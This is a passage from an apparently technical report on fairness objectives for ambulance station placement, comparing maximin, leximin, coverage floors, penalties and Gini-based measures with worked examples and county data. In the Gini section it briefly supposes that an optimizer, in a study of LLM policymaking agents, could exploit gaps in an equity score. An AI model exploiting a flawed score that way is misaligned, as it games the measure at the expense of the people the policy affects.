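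Rawls meant the principle for the design of basic institutions, not for single services. He used it to compare whole economic systems, and only those that already secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It applies to the distribution of "primary goods", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists as basic rights and freedoms, access to opportunities and positions of authority, money, and the social conditions that let people respect themselves. The list does not include ambulance response times. Rawls's least advantaged are also a social class, while the p-center model protects whichever zone is farthest from a station, even if the only household there is wealthy. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, raises a similar doubt about medicine, describing maximin as only loosely Rawlsian in inspiration. A planner can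 still choose maximin for ambulances, but needs reasons that apply to ambulances.

### The hostage problem

Suppose the district also contains a cabin that is 40 minutes away under every plan. The table lists the waits from longest to shortest.

| Plan | Longest wait | Second longest | Third longest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 40 (cabin) | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| P2 | 40 (cabin) | 18 | 11 | 6 |
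| P3 | 40 (cabin) | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| P4 | 40 (cabin) | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Maximin compares the plans only on the first column, where all four tie. It can't even rule out P4, which is slower than P3 everywhere except at the cabin, where the two are equal. A solver would return whichever plan it found first. This is the hostage problem, in which one place that no plan can help leaves every other place unprotected, including Village, which the planner could still help. Deleting the cabin from the data would restore the choice of P3, but then a new plan that reached the cabin sooner would get no credit for it.

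Four of Hanover County's 122 zones are more than 4 miles from every candidate station, so no plan can cover them. $D$ can't fall below the distance from the most isolated zone to its nearest candidate station. Once a plan reaches that value, more ambulances cannot improve its p-center score, so the model scores every placement of them equally.

No plan spends anything on the cabin. Chen and Hooker describe a worse case, in which the worst-off person can be helped, but only at enormous expense. Suppose a budget of 100 units is divided among four people. Three of them get one unit of benefit from each unit spent on them, and the fourth, who might have an incurable disease, gets a hundredth of a unit. Maximin gives everyone 0.97 units of benefit, and spends 97 of the 100 budget units on the fourth person to do so. Without the fourth person, the other three could have had 33 units each.

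Capping what one person may receive doesn't fully solve this. With a cap of 10 units, the fourth person's benefit can't exceed 0.1. Giving the other three a benefit of 0.1 each is then optimal under maximin, even though it leaves 89.7 units of the budget unspent, because spending them can't raise the minimum benefit.

### Leximin

Leximin is maximin with a rule for ties. It compares the worst-served zones first, and if they are equal, it compares the second worst-served, then the third, and so on. In the example with the cabin, leximin breaks the tie by comparing the waits in the second column, which are 25, 18, 12 and 15 minutes, and so restores P3. In the budget example, it holds the fourth person at 0.1 and splits the rest among the other three, who get 30 units each.

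Computing a leximin plan takes a sequence of optimization problems. Chen and Hooker, who call the rule leximax, describe a procedure that settles one person's benefit at a time, from the lowest up. For response times, let $t_i$ be the wait in zone $i$, and let $F$ be the set of zones that the solver has already settled, each at a wait of $\tau_i$. Every step solves

$$\text{minimize } D \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \le D \ \text{ for zones not in } F, \quad t_i \le \tau_i \ \text{ for zones in } F$$

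along with the usual constraints on stations. At the first step $F$ is empty and the problem is an ordinary p-center problem, measured in minutes. The solver then moves the worst-served zone into $F$ at the wait it has just found and minimizes the longest wait among the rest. In the example, the first step settles the cabin at 40 minutes and the second finds that 12 minutes is the best possible for everyone else, which only P3 achieves. A county with 122 zones could need 122 steps.

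Ties make this slower. Suppose two hamlets, A and B, both wait 20 minutes in the first solution. If the solver fixes A's wait at 20 minutes, it can cut B's to 12, but if it fixes B's instead, it can cut A's to 9. Only the second choice leads to the leximin plan, so the solver must try both to guarantee finding it, and every later tie adds more combinations. Other researchers have found a way to find the leximin plan in one optimization, but Chen and Hooker consider it impractical for most purposes because the objective needs very large coefficients.

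Leximin breaks maximin's ties but keeps the absolute priority for whoever is worst off. In a three-person example from Gibson's article, leximin ranks benefits of 6, 6 and 2 above benefits of 55, 5 and 2, because the lowest figures are equal and the second lowest is higher in the first set. Choosing the first set over the second gives one person one more unit and leaves another with 49 fewer.

The priority also makes the result sensitive to small errors in estimated driving times, which can easily be wrong by a minute on remote roads. If P4 reached the cabin in 39 minutes instead of 40, both maximin and leximin would switch from P3 to P4. The cabin would get help one minute sooner, but City would wait 5 minutes longer, and Town and Village would each wait 3 minutes longer.

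### The p-center in Hanover County

How much maximin reduces overall performance on real data depends on the map and the calls. Chanta's comparison of objectives in Hanover County, described in part earlier, included the p-center. It gives each ambulance its own station and calculates coverage as if ambulances were always available.

With five ambulances, the farthest zone was 12 miles from its nearest open station under the maximal covering model and 8 miles under the p-center model. At Chanta's assumed speed of 4 miles in 9 minutes, that shortens the drive from about 27 minutes to 18. But the p-center model put only 1,173 of the 1,711 calls within reach, compared with 1,559 under maximal covering. The last column below gives the loss as a share of the best achievable coverage, which is one form of what researchers call the price of fairness.

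| Ambulances | Calls covered, maximal covering | Calls covered, p-center | Coverage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,559 | 1,173 | 25% |
| 6 | 1,604 | 1,153 | 28% |
| 7 | 1,636 | 978 | 40% |
| 8 | 1,657 | 1,208 | 27% |
| 9 | 1,674 | 1,397 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,688 | 1,510 | 11% |

The p-center plan covered 195 fewer calls with seven ambulances than with five. This drop comes from the objective, because a planner given more ambulances could keep the existing stations, open new ones, and cover at least as many calls as before.

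This is partly because the p-center, like the Gini model in the same study, gives every zone equal weight. The optimizer will move a station out of a suburb with hundreds of calls if that puts it slightly closer to one remote zone, and each additional ambulance lets it rearrange all the stations for that purpose. Chanta considers it a fault that the model gives up coverage in densely populated areas to improve service for the worst-off zone.

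The other part is that many different sets of stations can leave the farthest zone at the same distance, and the p-center model ranks them all equally, however many calls they cover. Where this happened, Chanta reported the average over all the tied plans. The figure of 978 is therefore what a planner could expect from picking one at random, and some probably cover many more calls. To find the best one, the planner could run a second optimization that holds the farthest distance at its minimum and maximizes coverage. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate what a careful planner would have to give up, although the averages don't show by how much.

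Leximin would also break these ties, by looking at the second-farthest zone, then the third. It takes no account of calls, so it might recover little of the lost coverage.

### How much the worst-off can demand

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argued at length against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of Rawls's book. He first attacked it as a rule for personal decisions. Under maximin, someone offered a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse Chicago, because the plane might crash. This objection does little to weaken the case for maximin as a rule for sharing out a service. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that the rule for choosing under uncertainty and the principle of fair distribution are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the second that don't depend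 on the first. Village's long wait under P1 also happens on every call, so it isn't a remote possibility like the plane crash.

Harsanyi's objection to maximin as a moral principle is more serious. He objects that maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, even when that person gains very little and everyone else loses a great deal. Suppose the planner in the running example finds another plan, which reaches City in 6 minutes, Town in 9 and Village in 13. This plan covers 95 calls, as many as P1, its mean time is only 6.8 minutes, and Village waits about half as long as under P1. Maximin and leximin both rank P3 above it, because P3 reaches Village in 12 minutes. Choosing P3 saves Village's five callers a total of 5 minutes but adds a total of 365 minutes to the waits of callers in City and Town.

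Rawls answered Harsanyi's examples, such as a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two patients, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to small-scale cases. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that the examples do not depend on scale. A country must also decide whether its scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a case would have to involve before different moral principles applied.

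Harsanyi's argument is stronger than Rawls's, at least for ambulances. If Rawls's restriction on the difference principle holds, the principle doesn't apply to a county's station plan, which is much closer to the doctor's dilemma than to the design of an economy. Without the restriction, the principle does apply to the plan, but Harsanyi's objection does too.

Maximin and maximizing the total lead to different choices in Hanover County, even after allowing for the ties. Harsanyi believed that the two differ in some important cases, and Hanover County is one. Maximin would be easier to defend if such cases were rare. Harsanyi quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought that the two would have very similar consequences in practice, and that maximin would be unacceptable if they did not.

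A more promising defense limits maximin to basic needs. The goods on Rawls's list are things people need whatever else they want from life, and a reasonable chance of help in an emergency arguably belongs with them. On this view, a slightly faster ambulance in City can't make up for leaving Village with practically no service. This is a good reason to reject P1, but it doesn't justify choosing P3 over the plan that reaches Village in 13 minutes, unless something important happens between the twelfth minute and the thirteenth. Once a need is met, its claim to priority weakens, but maximin gives the worst-served zone absolute priority however good its service is. The argument from basic needs therefore supports guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of service rather than making the lowest level as high as possible.

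A guarantee can also sacrifice much less overall performance. Gupta (2026) presented a county-scale emergency model that guarantees every zone a minimum share of patients treated. The worst-served zone had 0.01% of its patients treated under a rule based on proximity and 17.4% under the guarantee. The countywide share also rose slightly, from 28.3% to 29.4%. One model can't establish that this is typical, but it shows that protecting the worst-served zone need not lower the total share treated when the alternative is a crude rule rather than an optimal plan.

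Harsanyi himself accepted maximin as a practical approximation. He argued that if a study based on maximin recommended a top tax rate of 50%, someone who cared about total welfare could conclude that the right rate was no higher. The p-center model can supply a similar bound, because it finds the shortest distance limit that a given number of stations can meet everywhere. In Hanover County, no placement of five stations puts every zone less than 8 miles from a station, so a planner who wants to guarantee a shorter distance needs more stations or has to exempt some zones.

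## Guaranteeing a minimum: coverage floors

A coverage floor is a constraint that guarantees every zone or group a minimum level of service. The planner sets the minimum, discards every plan that falls short of it, and chooses the remaining plan that scores best on the objective. Unlike maximin, a floor requires no further improvement once every zone has reached the minimum.

Shehadeh and Snyder (2021), in *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location*, point out that a planner can put a measure of equity in the objective, the constraints or both. In their example, a planner minimizes the gap in unmet demand between income groups and caps unmet demand in each area.

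Set covering consists almost entirely of floors, one for every zone. The second, longer distance limit that Church and ReVelle proposed is a looser floor, which a planner can combine with maximal covering. If $M_i$ is the set of stations within the longer distance of zone $i$, the planner adds one line to the maximal covering model:

$$\sum_{j \in M_i} x_j \ge 1 \ \text{ for every zone } i$$

Planners still use this structure. *Where to place emergency ambulance vehicles*, a study of a county in northeastern Iran, maximizes coverage under a constraint that keeps service acceptable for all calls.

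### How the level changes the plan

Suppose the planner in the running example maximizes 9-minute coverage but lets no zone wait more than 20 minutes. This limit rules out P1, where Village waits 25 minutes. Of the other three plans, P2 covers the most calls, 80 of 100. Compared with P1, Village's wait falls to 18 minutes, but Town's rises from 8 minutes to 11, so its 15 calls are no longer covered.

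If the planner tightens the floor to 15 minutes, P2 fails too. Coverage drops to zero, and P3 ties with P4, although P4 is slower everywhere.

| Longest wait allowed | Plans that qualify | Choice by coverage | Calls covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes or more | P1, P2, P3, P4 | P1 | 95 |
| 18 to under 25 | P2, P3, P4 | P2 | 80 |
| 15 to under 18 | P3, P4 | P3 and P4 tie | 0 |
| 12 to under 15 | P3 | P3 | 0 |
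| Under 12 | none | none | – |

A small change to a floor can therefore cause a large loss of coverage. Tightening it from 24 minutes to 18 loses no covered calls, but tightening it to 17 loses all 80. A planner who picks a round number without testing nearby values can't know whether a slightly different floor would change coverage a lot or not at all.

The objective causes the tie between P3 and P4. A floor only removes plans, so a poor objective can still lead to a poor choice among those that remain. If the planner minimized the mean time per call instead, they would choose P3 under the 15-minute floor, because its mean is 10.4 minutes and P4's is 15.

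A floor also avoids maximin's worst flaw when a good plan is available. The plan from the discussion of Harsanyi reaches City in 6 minutes, Town in 9 and Village in 13, so it meets a 15-minute floor, and it covers 95 calls. The planner would choose it under the floor, but under maximin would still have to choose P3, which reaches Village one minute sooner.

A floor can also be relative. Shehadeh and Snyder describe a constraint that keeps the ratio of the lowest outcome to the highest above a set value. In the running example, requiring the shortest wait to be at least 90% of the longest would rule out every plan except P4, the dominated plan. A floor stated in minutes avoids this defect because lengthening City's wait never helps a plan meet it.

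### Hard floors and penalties

The planner can also keep a plan that misses the floor and subtract a penalty from its score. Suppose the penalty is $c$ covered calls for each minute beyond the 20-minute limit. P1 then scores $95 - 5c$ and P2 scores 80, so P1 ranks higher whenever $c$ is less than 3. A planner who set $c = 2$ would choose P1 and leave Village with a 25-minute wait, even though the planning documents mention a 20-minute limit.

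In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against penalties in deep learning, where developers often add a safety or fairness requirement to the training objective with a fixed weight. They object that the weight sets how the requirement trades off against other goals, not the level it must reach. A developer can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning to anyone else. Others can check and contest a stated limit, and a developer who loosens it has to do so visibly.

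They also found weights hard to set. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for a certain class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit that target. The closest one that met the requirement overshot it and gave 74% accuracy. A method that raises the weight during training when the model violates the requirement, and lowers it when the model exceeds the requirement, reached the target with 84% accuracy. It worked for 15 of the 20 settings they tried. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, so the experiment is evidence that weights are hard to tune but doesn't show that no suitable weight exists.

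They still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, and they exempt from their criticism classical methods that penalize only the violation itself. The penalty on P1 is of that kind, and any $c$ above 3 gives the same plan as the hard floor. The risk is leaving $c$ at a value that nobody has checked against the guarantee.

### Reliability floors

A station within reach is little use if its only ambulance is out. A reliability floor therefore requires a free vehicle nearby with at least a set probability, $\alpha$. If each vehicle is busy a fraction $q$ of the time, independently of the others, all $k$ vehicles near a zone are busy with probability $q^k$. The floor then becomes a minimum number of vehicles:

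$$1 - q^k \ge \alpha \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad k \ge \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln q}$$

When ambulances are busy 30% of the time, having one within reach gives a zone 70% reliability, two give 91% and three give 97.3%. A 90% floor requires two ambulances within reach of every zone. If City, Town and Village each have a station that covers only its own calls, as in the earlier calculation, the district needs six ambulances. Applying the same busy rate everywhere overstates Village's needs, since an ambulance that served only Village would seldom be out.

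*The Maximum Availability Location Problem* (ReVelle and Hogan, 1989) presents a model for planners who have too few vehicles to do this everywhere. It places a fixed number of vehicles so that as many people as possible have one free within the time limit with reliability $\alpha$, and the paper solves it for a network representing Baltimore. The model counts people only if their coverage meets that reliability, so it guarantees nothing to places that fall short. With four ambulances and a 90% requirement, it would put two in City, two in Town and none in Village. A fifth ambulance would not change the score, because Village counts only once it has two.

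*Maximum Availability/Reliability Models for Selecting Ambulance Station and Vehicle Locations* (Erkut, Ingolfsson and Budge, 2008) criticizes this family of models for counting only the calls from zones that pass the reliability test, when most services report the share of all calls they reach in time. In the four-ambulance example, Daskin's model would put three in City and one in Town and cover an expected 88.3 calls, against 86.5 for the reliability plan. When Erkut and colleagues tried a reliability model on data from Edmonton with 16 ambulances, its expected coverage ranged from 70.5% to 89.7%, depending on two probability settings that ambulance managers do not normally track. Maximizing expected coverage directly gave 90.3%. They estimate that one percentage point of coverage at that level is worth roughly one ambulance.

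They also object to reliability floors in every zone because of their cost. In their example, a central town makes 96% of the calls and four outlying places make 1% each, all too far apart to help one another. Guaranteeing 90% reliability in each place takes six ambulances, two in the center and one in each outlying place. They state that two in the center are enough to reach 90% of all calls. The standard queueing formula gives only about 89%, so strictly meeting the 90% target would take a third ambulance, which is still half as many as the floors require.

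The mismatch with reported coverage is a good reason not to maximize reliability. It is a weaker argument against a floor, which exists to stop a good overall figure from hiding a place with no service. In the example, the cheap plan's overall figure hides such a place, and Erkut and colleagues concede that nobody could defend the plan as a way to design a real service.

A requirement for extra vehicles can resemble a floor without guaranteeing every region a minimum level of coverage. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* describes its planning model as ensuring that at least two ambulances can reach each region within 10 minutes. But this requirement probably applies only to the regions that the model counts as covered, because the model also maximizes the share of calls from covered regions, which would always be 100% if every region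 met the requirement.

### Separate standards for urban and rural areas

The separate urban and rural standards described earlier can also serve as floors. In the American version that Chanta takes from Fitch (2005), in *Response times*, the limits for 90% of calls are 8 minutes 59 seconds in urban areas and 14 minutes 59 seconds in rural ones. The planner gives each zone the time limit for its class and adds one constraint for each class $G$:

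$$\sum_{i \in G} h_i y_i \ge 0.9 \sum_{i \in G} h_i$$

A floor that requires on-time responses to at least 90% of rural calls protects rural callers as a group. But the 10% of calls that are allowed late responses could all come from the same few hamlets.

None of the four plans in the running example meets both standards if City is urban and Town and Village are rural. P1 and P2 reach City in time but reach only 15 of the 20 rural calls in time. P3 reaches all 20 rural calls in time but reaches City a minute late. Under Norway's targets of 12 minutes for urban areas and 25 for rural ones, P1 would meet the target everywhere, and maximizing coverage would leave Village waiting 25 minutes, which is within the rural target.

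The planner also has to decide which places are rural. Van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues (2019) studied the Vestfold region in *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway*. A government recommendation there counts a population center as urban if it has more than 10,000 inhabitants, which makes the town of Holmestrand rural, with a 25-minute target. Health staff consider this unacceptable, and the hospital trust treats the town as urban. Lowering the cutoff to 7,000 moved 13 one-kilometer squares into the urban class, nine of them around Holmestrand. The classification rule changed the study's results significantly.

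The model uses the two targets to define coverage and then maximizes the total. The looser rural target makes rural calls easier to cover, but it doesn't guarantee rural areas a minimum level of coverage. As ambulances get busier, the model moves them from rural areas to provide backup in towns. It uses the northernmost base, in the rural part of the region, only when enough ambulances are available.

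Actual service also often falls short of published standards. Ambulances reached 90% of patients within 12 minutes in urban areas and 26 in rural ones, according to records from 485 American agencies summarized by NEJM. A planner who copied the usual standards into a model as hard constraints might find that no affordable plan met them.

### Finding the price of a floor

Before choosing a level, a planner can calculate what each level would cost. The ε-constraint method does this by optimizing one goal, putting a bound (ε) on the other, and solving the problem again each time the bound moves. Chanta used it in Hanover County to compare expected coverage with the number of rural zones out of reach. With $r_i$ equal to 1 if zone $i$ is rural, and $y_{i1}$ equal to 1 if at least one ambulance is within reach of it, the problem is

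$$\text{maximize expected coverage} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i\,(1 - y_{i1}) \le \varepsilon$$

The solver starts without a bound, and the best plan for five ambulances leaves 63 rural zones uncovered. The planner then sets ε to 62, solves again, and continues down to 26, below which no plan exists. Chanta bounded the zones and maximized the calls because there are only a few dozen possible values for the zones, while bounding the calls would have taken about a thousand runs. Each run took one or two seconds. Finally, the planner drops every plan that another plan beats on one goal and at least equals on the other. Twelve plans remained, including these five:

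| Rural zones uncovered | Expected calls covered (of 1,711) | Coverage given up, compared with the best plan | Calls given up per rural zone gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1,260.3 | – | – |
| 46 | 1,238.0 | 1.8% | 1.3 |
| 41 | 1,210.8 | 3.9% | 5.4 |
| 30 | 1,082.4 | 14.1% | 11.7 |
| 26 | 515.0 | 59.1% | 141.9 |

Covering the first 17 zones lowers expected coverage only slightly. The planner moves the second ambulance at an urban station to a rural station of its own, so urban callers have less backup when the nearest ambulance is out, but the number of calls from places with no ambulance in reach falls from 296 to 219.

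The plan with 30 uncovered zones continues in the same direction, with one ambulance at each of five stations. Covering the last four zones leaves a single ambulance at an urban station, puts 982 calls out of reach, and removes more than half of the remaining coverage. A planner who asked only for the fewest uncovered rural zones would get this plan. The full list shows that stopping four zones earlier would double the coverage.

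The bound limits how many rural zones go without cover but not which ones, so the optimizer can leave out those most expensive to reach. Guaranteeing cover for a particular hamlet requires a separate constraint.

### Why a weighted sum misses some compromises

A planner could instead subtract a fixed number of calls, $w$, for each uncovered rural zone and maximize the result. Varying $w$ also produces a range of plans, but in Hanover County no value of $w$ produces five of the twelve, those with 61, 45, 37, 32 and 27 uncovered zones.

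Suppose a planner wants no more than 40 uncovered rural zones. The best plan within that limit leaves 37 zones uncovered and covers 1,169.2 calls. Of the twelve plans, the two closest to it leave 41 zones uncovered and cover 1,210.8 calls, and leave 35 uncovered and cover 1,160.5. If $w$ is below about 10.4 calls per zone, the plan with 41 uncovered zones scores higher than the plan with 37. If $w$ is above about 4.4, the plan with 35 scores higher than the plan with 37. Every possible weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so no weight gives the plan with 37 the highest score.

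On a graph of the two goals, the station plans that offer the best compromises can form a frontier with dents, because a planner can't open half a station. Maximizing a weighted sum of the goals never selects a plan in a dent, because some other plan scores higher for any choice of weights. In problems where the frontier has no dents, suitable weights can reach every compromise. The ε-constraint method works whatever the frontier's shape, because it optimizes one goal while keeping the other within a bound.

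In Hanover County the loss is modest. A planner who relies on weights to meet the limit of 40 would have to take the plan with 35 uncovered zones and give up 8.7 expected calls. The loss is never more than 16 calls, except at the extreme limit of 27 zones. The more practical drawback is that a county board can't tell from a weight of 6 calls per zone how many zones will go without cover, as it can from a limit of 40.

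### Choosing what to guarantee

The size of the area that receives the guarantee can matter as much as the level guaranteed. *The Capacitated p-Location Problem with Territorial Coverage Constraint* (Albuquerque, Figueiredo and Genre-Grandpierre, 2026) studies cinemas in southeastern France, where local politicians may see a district without its own cinema as badly served even if there is one just across the boundary. The model minimizes total travel time. Guaranteeing at least one cinema to each of 51 groups of municipalities raised that total by less than 1.1%, while guaranteeing one to each of 192 smaller districts, called cantons, raised it by up to 85%.

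The peak came when there were exactly 192 cinemas to place. Each canton had to receive one, however few people lived there, which left no extra cinemas for the cities. Average travel time rose from 6.4 to 11.9 minutes. The longest trip became shorter and the Gini coefficient fell, which Albuquerque and colleagues count as a gain in equity. But the share of people more than 30 minutes from their assigned cinema rose from 0.55% to 6.83%, because cinemas in crowded areas filled up. The floor guaranteed each canton a cinema, but for many residents that was a poor proxy for access, so a planner who cares about travel time should define the floor in terms of travel time.

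### When no plan meets the floor

Four of Hanover County's zones are more than 4 miles from every station, so even unlimited ambulances could cover at most 98.8% of the county's calls. A floor that requires an ambulance within 4 miles of every zone is therefore infeasible, and a solver given that floor returns no plan, even for the other 118 zones.

*Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025) notes that requiring strictly equal coverage across groups can also make a problem infeasible. In that case, the planner can build another station, set a looser limit for the zones concerned, or exempt them by name. Naming them at least makes the exception public, so residents can dispute it. When there are fewer cinemas than municipalities, Albuquerque and colleagues instead allow at most one per municipality, which spreads the cinemas over as many municipalities as possible.

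A hard 20-minute floor rejects all four plans because the cabin is 40 minutes away under every one of them. A penalty for each minute over the limit avoids this problem. The cabin adds the same penalty to every plan, so the ranking of P1 to P4 doesn't change and Village keeps its protection. The planner still has to report that the cabin lacks the promised service. An AI agent given a floor it cannot satisfy needs explicit instructions, which a later section covers.

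### Service above the floor, and who sets the level

Once a zone meets the floor, serving it faster has no effect on whether a plan satisfies the constraint. Under a 20-minute floor and a 9-minute coverage objective, a plan that reached Village in 10 minutes would score the same as one that took 20, if City and Town had the same times in both. The optimizer will therefore let Village's response time rise toward 20 minutes whenever that adds a little coverage elsewhere. An objective that counts every minute, such as the mean time per call, gives some value to improvements beyond the floor, but only a little for Village because it has a small share of the calls. A planner can also set several floors, as the United Kingdom did when it supplemented its 8-minute target with a longer limit for 95% of calls.

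Medical evidence is of limited use in choosing the level. *Response time effectiveness*, an observational study of one urban ambulance service, found better survival when help came within 5 minutes, but the risk of death was generally flat beyond that. It found little evidence that a tighter standard would save lives if it was still longer than 5 minutes. This doesn't contradict the steep survival curves for cardiac arrest, because the study covered emergency calls in general. Jay Fitch, a consultant to ambulance services, likewise told EMS World in 2015 that only a few types of call clinically require extremely short response times. Neither source can establish how long a rural caller may reasonably wait.

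According to *Assessing meaningful response times*, from the European Emergency Number Association, services should respect everyone's equal right to a prompt response and also use resources cost-effectively. These aims conflict in a place like Village, and an analyst has no special authority to choose between them. The analyst should work out which levels are feasible and what each would require giving up, and an elected body that answers to both urban and rural residents should choose among them. In Hanover County, that body would have to decide whether putting 17 more rural zones within reach of an ambulance is worth answering about 22 fewer calls in time each year, and whether reaching another five zones is worth losing 27 more.

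## Penalizing inequality: the Gini coefficient and envy

A coverage floor guarantees Village a minimum level of service but doesn't limit how much better City's service can be. If the floor sets a maximum wait of 20 minutes, it allows a plan with waits of 4 minutes in City and 20 in Village, as well as one with waits of 18 and 20. A planner who objects to the gap itself can add a measure of it to the objective, so that more unequal plans score worse.

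### How the Gini coefficient works

The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. Drezner, Drezner and Guyse (2009), in *Equitable service by a facility*, made it the objective for placing a facility. For response times, it is the average difference between two zones, divided by twice the mean. With $n$ zones, $t_i$ for the response time in zone $i$ and $\bar t$ for the mean of these times,

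$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k |t_i - t_k|}{2\,n^2\,\bar t}$$

In P1, the gaps are 3 minutes between City and Town, 17 between Town and Village, and 20 between City and Village. The double sum counts each gap twice, which makes 80 minutes. It also includes each zone's comparison with itself, so dividing by all nine comparisons gives an average difference of 8.9 minutes. The mean of the three times is 12.7 minutes, and dividing the average difference by twice this mean gives a Gini coefficient of 0.351.

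| Plan | City, Town, Village | Mean, zones counted equally | Sum of the three gaps | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5, 8, 25 min | 12.7 min | 40 min | 0.351 |
| P2 | 6, 11, 18 min | 11.7 min | 24 min | 0.229 |
| P3 | 10, 12, 12 min | 11.3 min | 4 min | 0.039 |
| P4 | 15, 15, 15 min | 15 min | 0 min | 0 |

Economists originally defined the coefficient with a graph called the Lorenz curve. To draw it for P1, the planner orders the zones from the shortest wait to the longest and plots their cumulative share of the total waiting time. City is one of the three zones and has 13% of the 38 minutes, and City and Town together have 34%. If all waits were equal, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve, which for P1 is again 0.351.

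### Levelling down

A planner who minimizes only the Gini coefficient will choose P4, although P3 is faster in all three zones. This is levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-served worse off without helping anyone. Any measure that equals zero when all zones are equal has this problem, because no plan can score better than P4, however slow P4 is.

A second problem with the Gini coefficient is that it divides by the mean, so it can fall when everyone waits longer. Adding 10 minutes to every wait in P1 leaves the gaps between waits unchanged but lowers the coefficient from 0.351 to 0.196. That is lower than P2's coefficient, although P2 has shorter waits everywhere and smaller gaps than P1 with the added delay.

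*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (Walsh, 2025) shows the same bias toward long distances when people live along a line. Suppose eight people live in the middle of a one-kilometer street and one lives at each end. With a facility in the middle, eight people travel no distance, two travel half a kilometer, and the Gini coefficient is 0.8. Moving the facility to one end helps only the person who lives there. The eight in the middle must now travel half a kilometer and the person at the far end a full kilometer, but the coefficient drops to 0.18.

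Walsh recommends calculating the coefficient from benefits instead, with each person's benefit equal to 1 minus the distance in kilometers. The middle then scores 0.089 and the end 0.18, so the facility stays in the middle. This corrects the bias toward long distances, but it doesn't prevent levelling down in the running example. If each zone's benefit is 30 minutes minus its response time, P4 gives every zone a benefit of 15 and still has a coefficient of zero.

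*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) uses a Gini score of this kind. It measures how much a policy proposed by AI agents reduces infections and deaths in each state, and scores equity as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of these improvements. A policy that cut deaths by 1% in every state would get the same perfect score as one that cut them by 40% in every state. The calculation also uses only non-negative improvements, so it leaves out the size of any harm to states that end up worse off. These gaps matter little when the score is only used to describe a policy, but an optimizer told to maximize the score could exploit both.

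The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then P4 must be better than P3 in at least one respect, although nobody in the district is better off under it. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) cites Parfit for a related point, that minimizing inequality gives no particular priority to the less advantaged. Closing a gap by slowing City down counts as much as closing it by speeding Village up. An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, so P4 can be better in one respect and still worse overall. This is reasonable, but it means the objective must contain something besides equality.

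Levelling down can't happen when the total to be shared is fixed. *Improving spatial equity-oriented location-allocation models of urban medical facilities* (Tao, Dai and Song, 2023) studies how to distribute 19,924 doctors among 71 hospitals in Shenzhen, China. With its measure of access, the average per resident always equals the number of doctors divided by the population. Every plan has the same average, so a plan that is worse for some areas must be better for others. Levelling down can happen with ambulance stations, because moving them changes the average response time.

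### Adding a penalty to the mean

The usual remedy is to minimize a weighted sum of the average wait and the inequality, such as the mean time per call plus λ times the Gini coefficient. Moving from P1 to P2 adds 0.9 minutes to the mean and lowers the coefficient by 0.122, so P2 scores better once λ exceeds 0.9 divided by 0.122, or about 7.4. The thresholds for the other switches are calculated the same way.

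| λ | Plan with the best score | Mean time per call | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.4 | P1 | 6.45 min | 0.351 |
| 7.4 to 16 | P2 | 7.35 min | 0.229 |
| 16 to 117 | P3 | 10.4 min | 0.039 |
| Above 117 | P4 | 15 min | 0 |

The λ threshold of 117 applies only to the choice among these four plans, so a lower value is not necessarily safe. For example, if λ is 40 and crews could reach City in 9 minutes instead of 10 under P3, with no change in Town or Village, the mean would fall by 0.8 minutes. But the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.039 to 0.061, and the total score would go from 11.97 to 12.02. The optimizer would therefore reject a change that helps 80 of every 100 callers and makes no one wait longer.

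Like the penalty weights in the previous section, λ is hard to interpret. At λ = 20, lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.1 offsets a 2-minute increase in everyone's time.

### A penalty that never rewards worse service

A small change to the formula removes the risk of levelling down. It relies on the fact that the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them:

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

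For waits of 6 and 18 minutes, the average is 12 and half the difference is 6, which makes 18.

Now draw two zones at random, allowing the same zone to come up twice, and note the longer of the two waits. Over many draws, the first term averages out to the mean wait, $\bar t$. The second averages out to half of $\Delta$, the average absolute difference between two zones. The expected longer wait is therefore

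$$E[\max] = \bar t + \frac{\Delta}{2} = \bar t\,(1+G)$$

If any zone's wait gets shorter, the longer wait in a draw either gets shorter too or stays the same. It can't increase, so an improvement in one zone can't worsen this score. The planner can also give the difference less weight, using a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar t + \beta\,\frac{\Delta}{2} = (1-\beta)\,\bar t + \beta\,E[\max]$$

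The right-hand side is a mixture of the mean wait and the expected longer wait. Neither rises when a zone's wait gets shorter, so a dominated plan never scores better than the plan that dominates it. If the penalty weight exceeds 1, the weight on the mean becomes negative and this argument fails. With equally weighted zones, the exact limit on the penalty weight is $n/(n-1)$, which is 1.5 for three zones but only about 1.008 for Hanover County's 122.

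In practice, the planner multiplies the Gini coefficient by the mean before adding it to the score, so that every term is in minutes. $\beta$ then has a natural range, which λ lacks.

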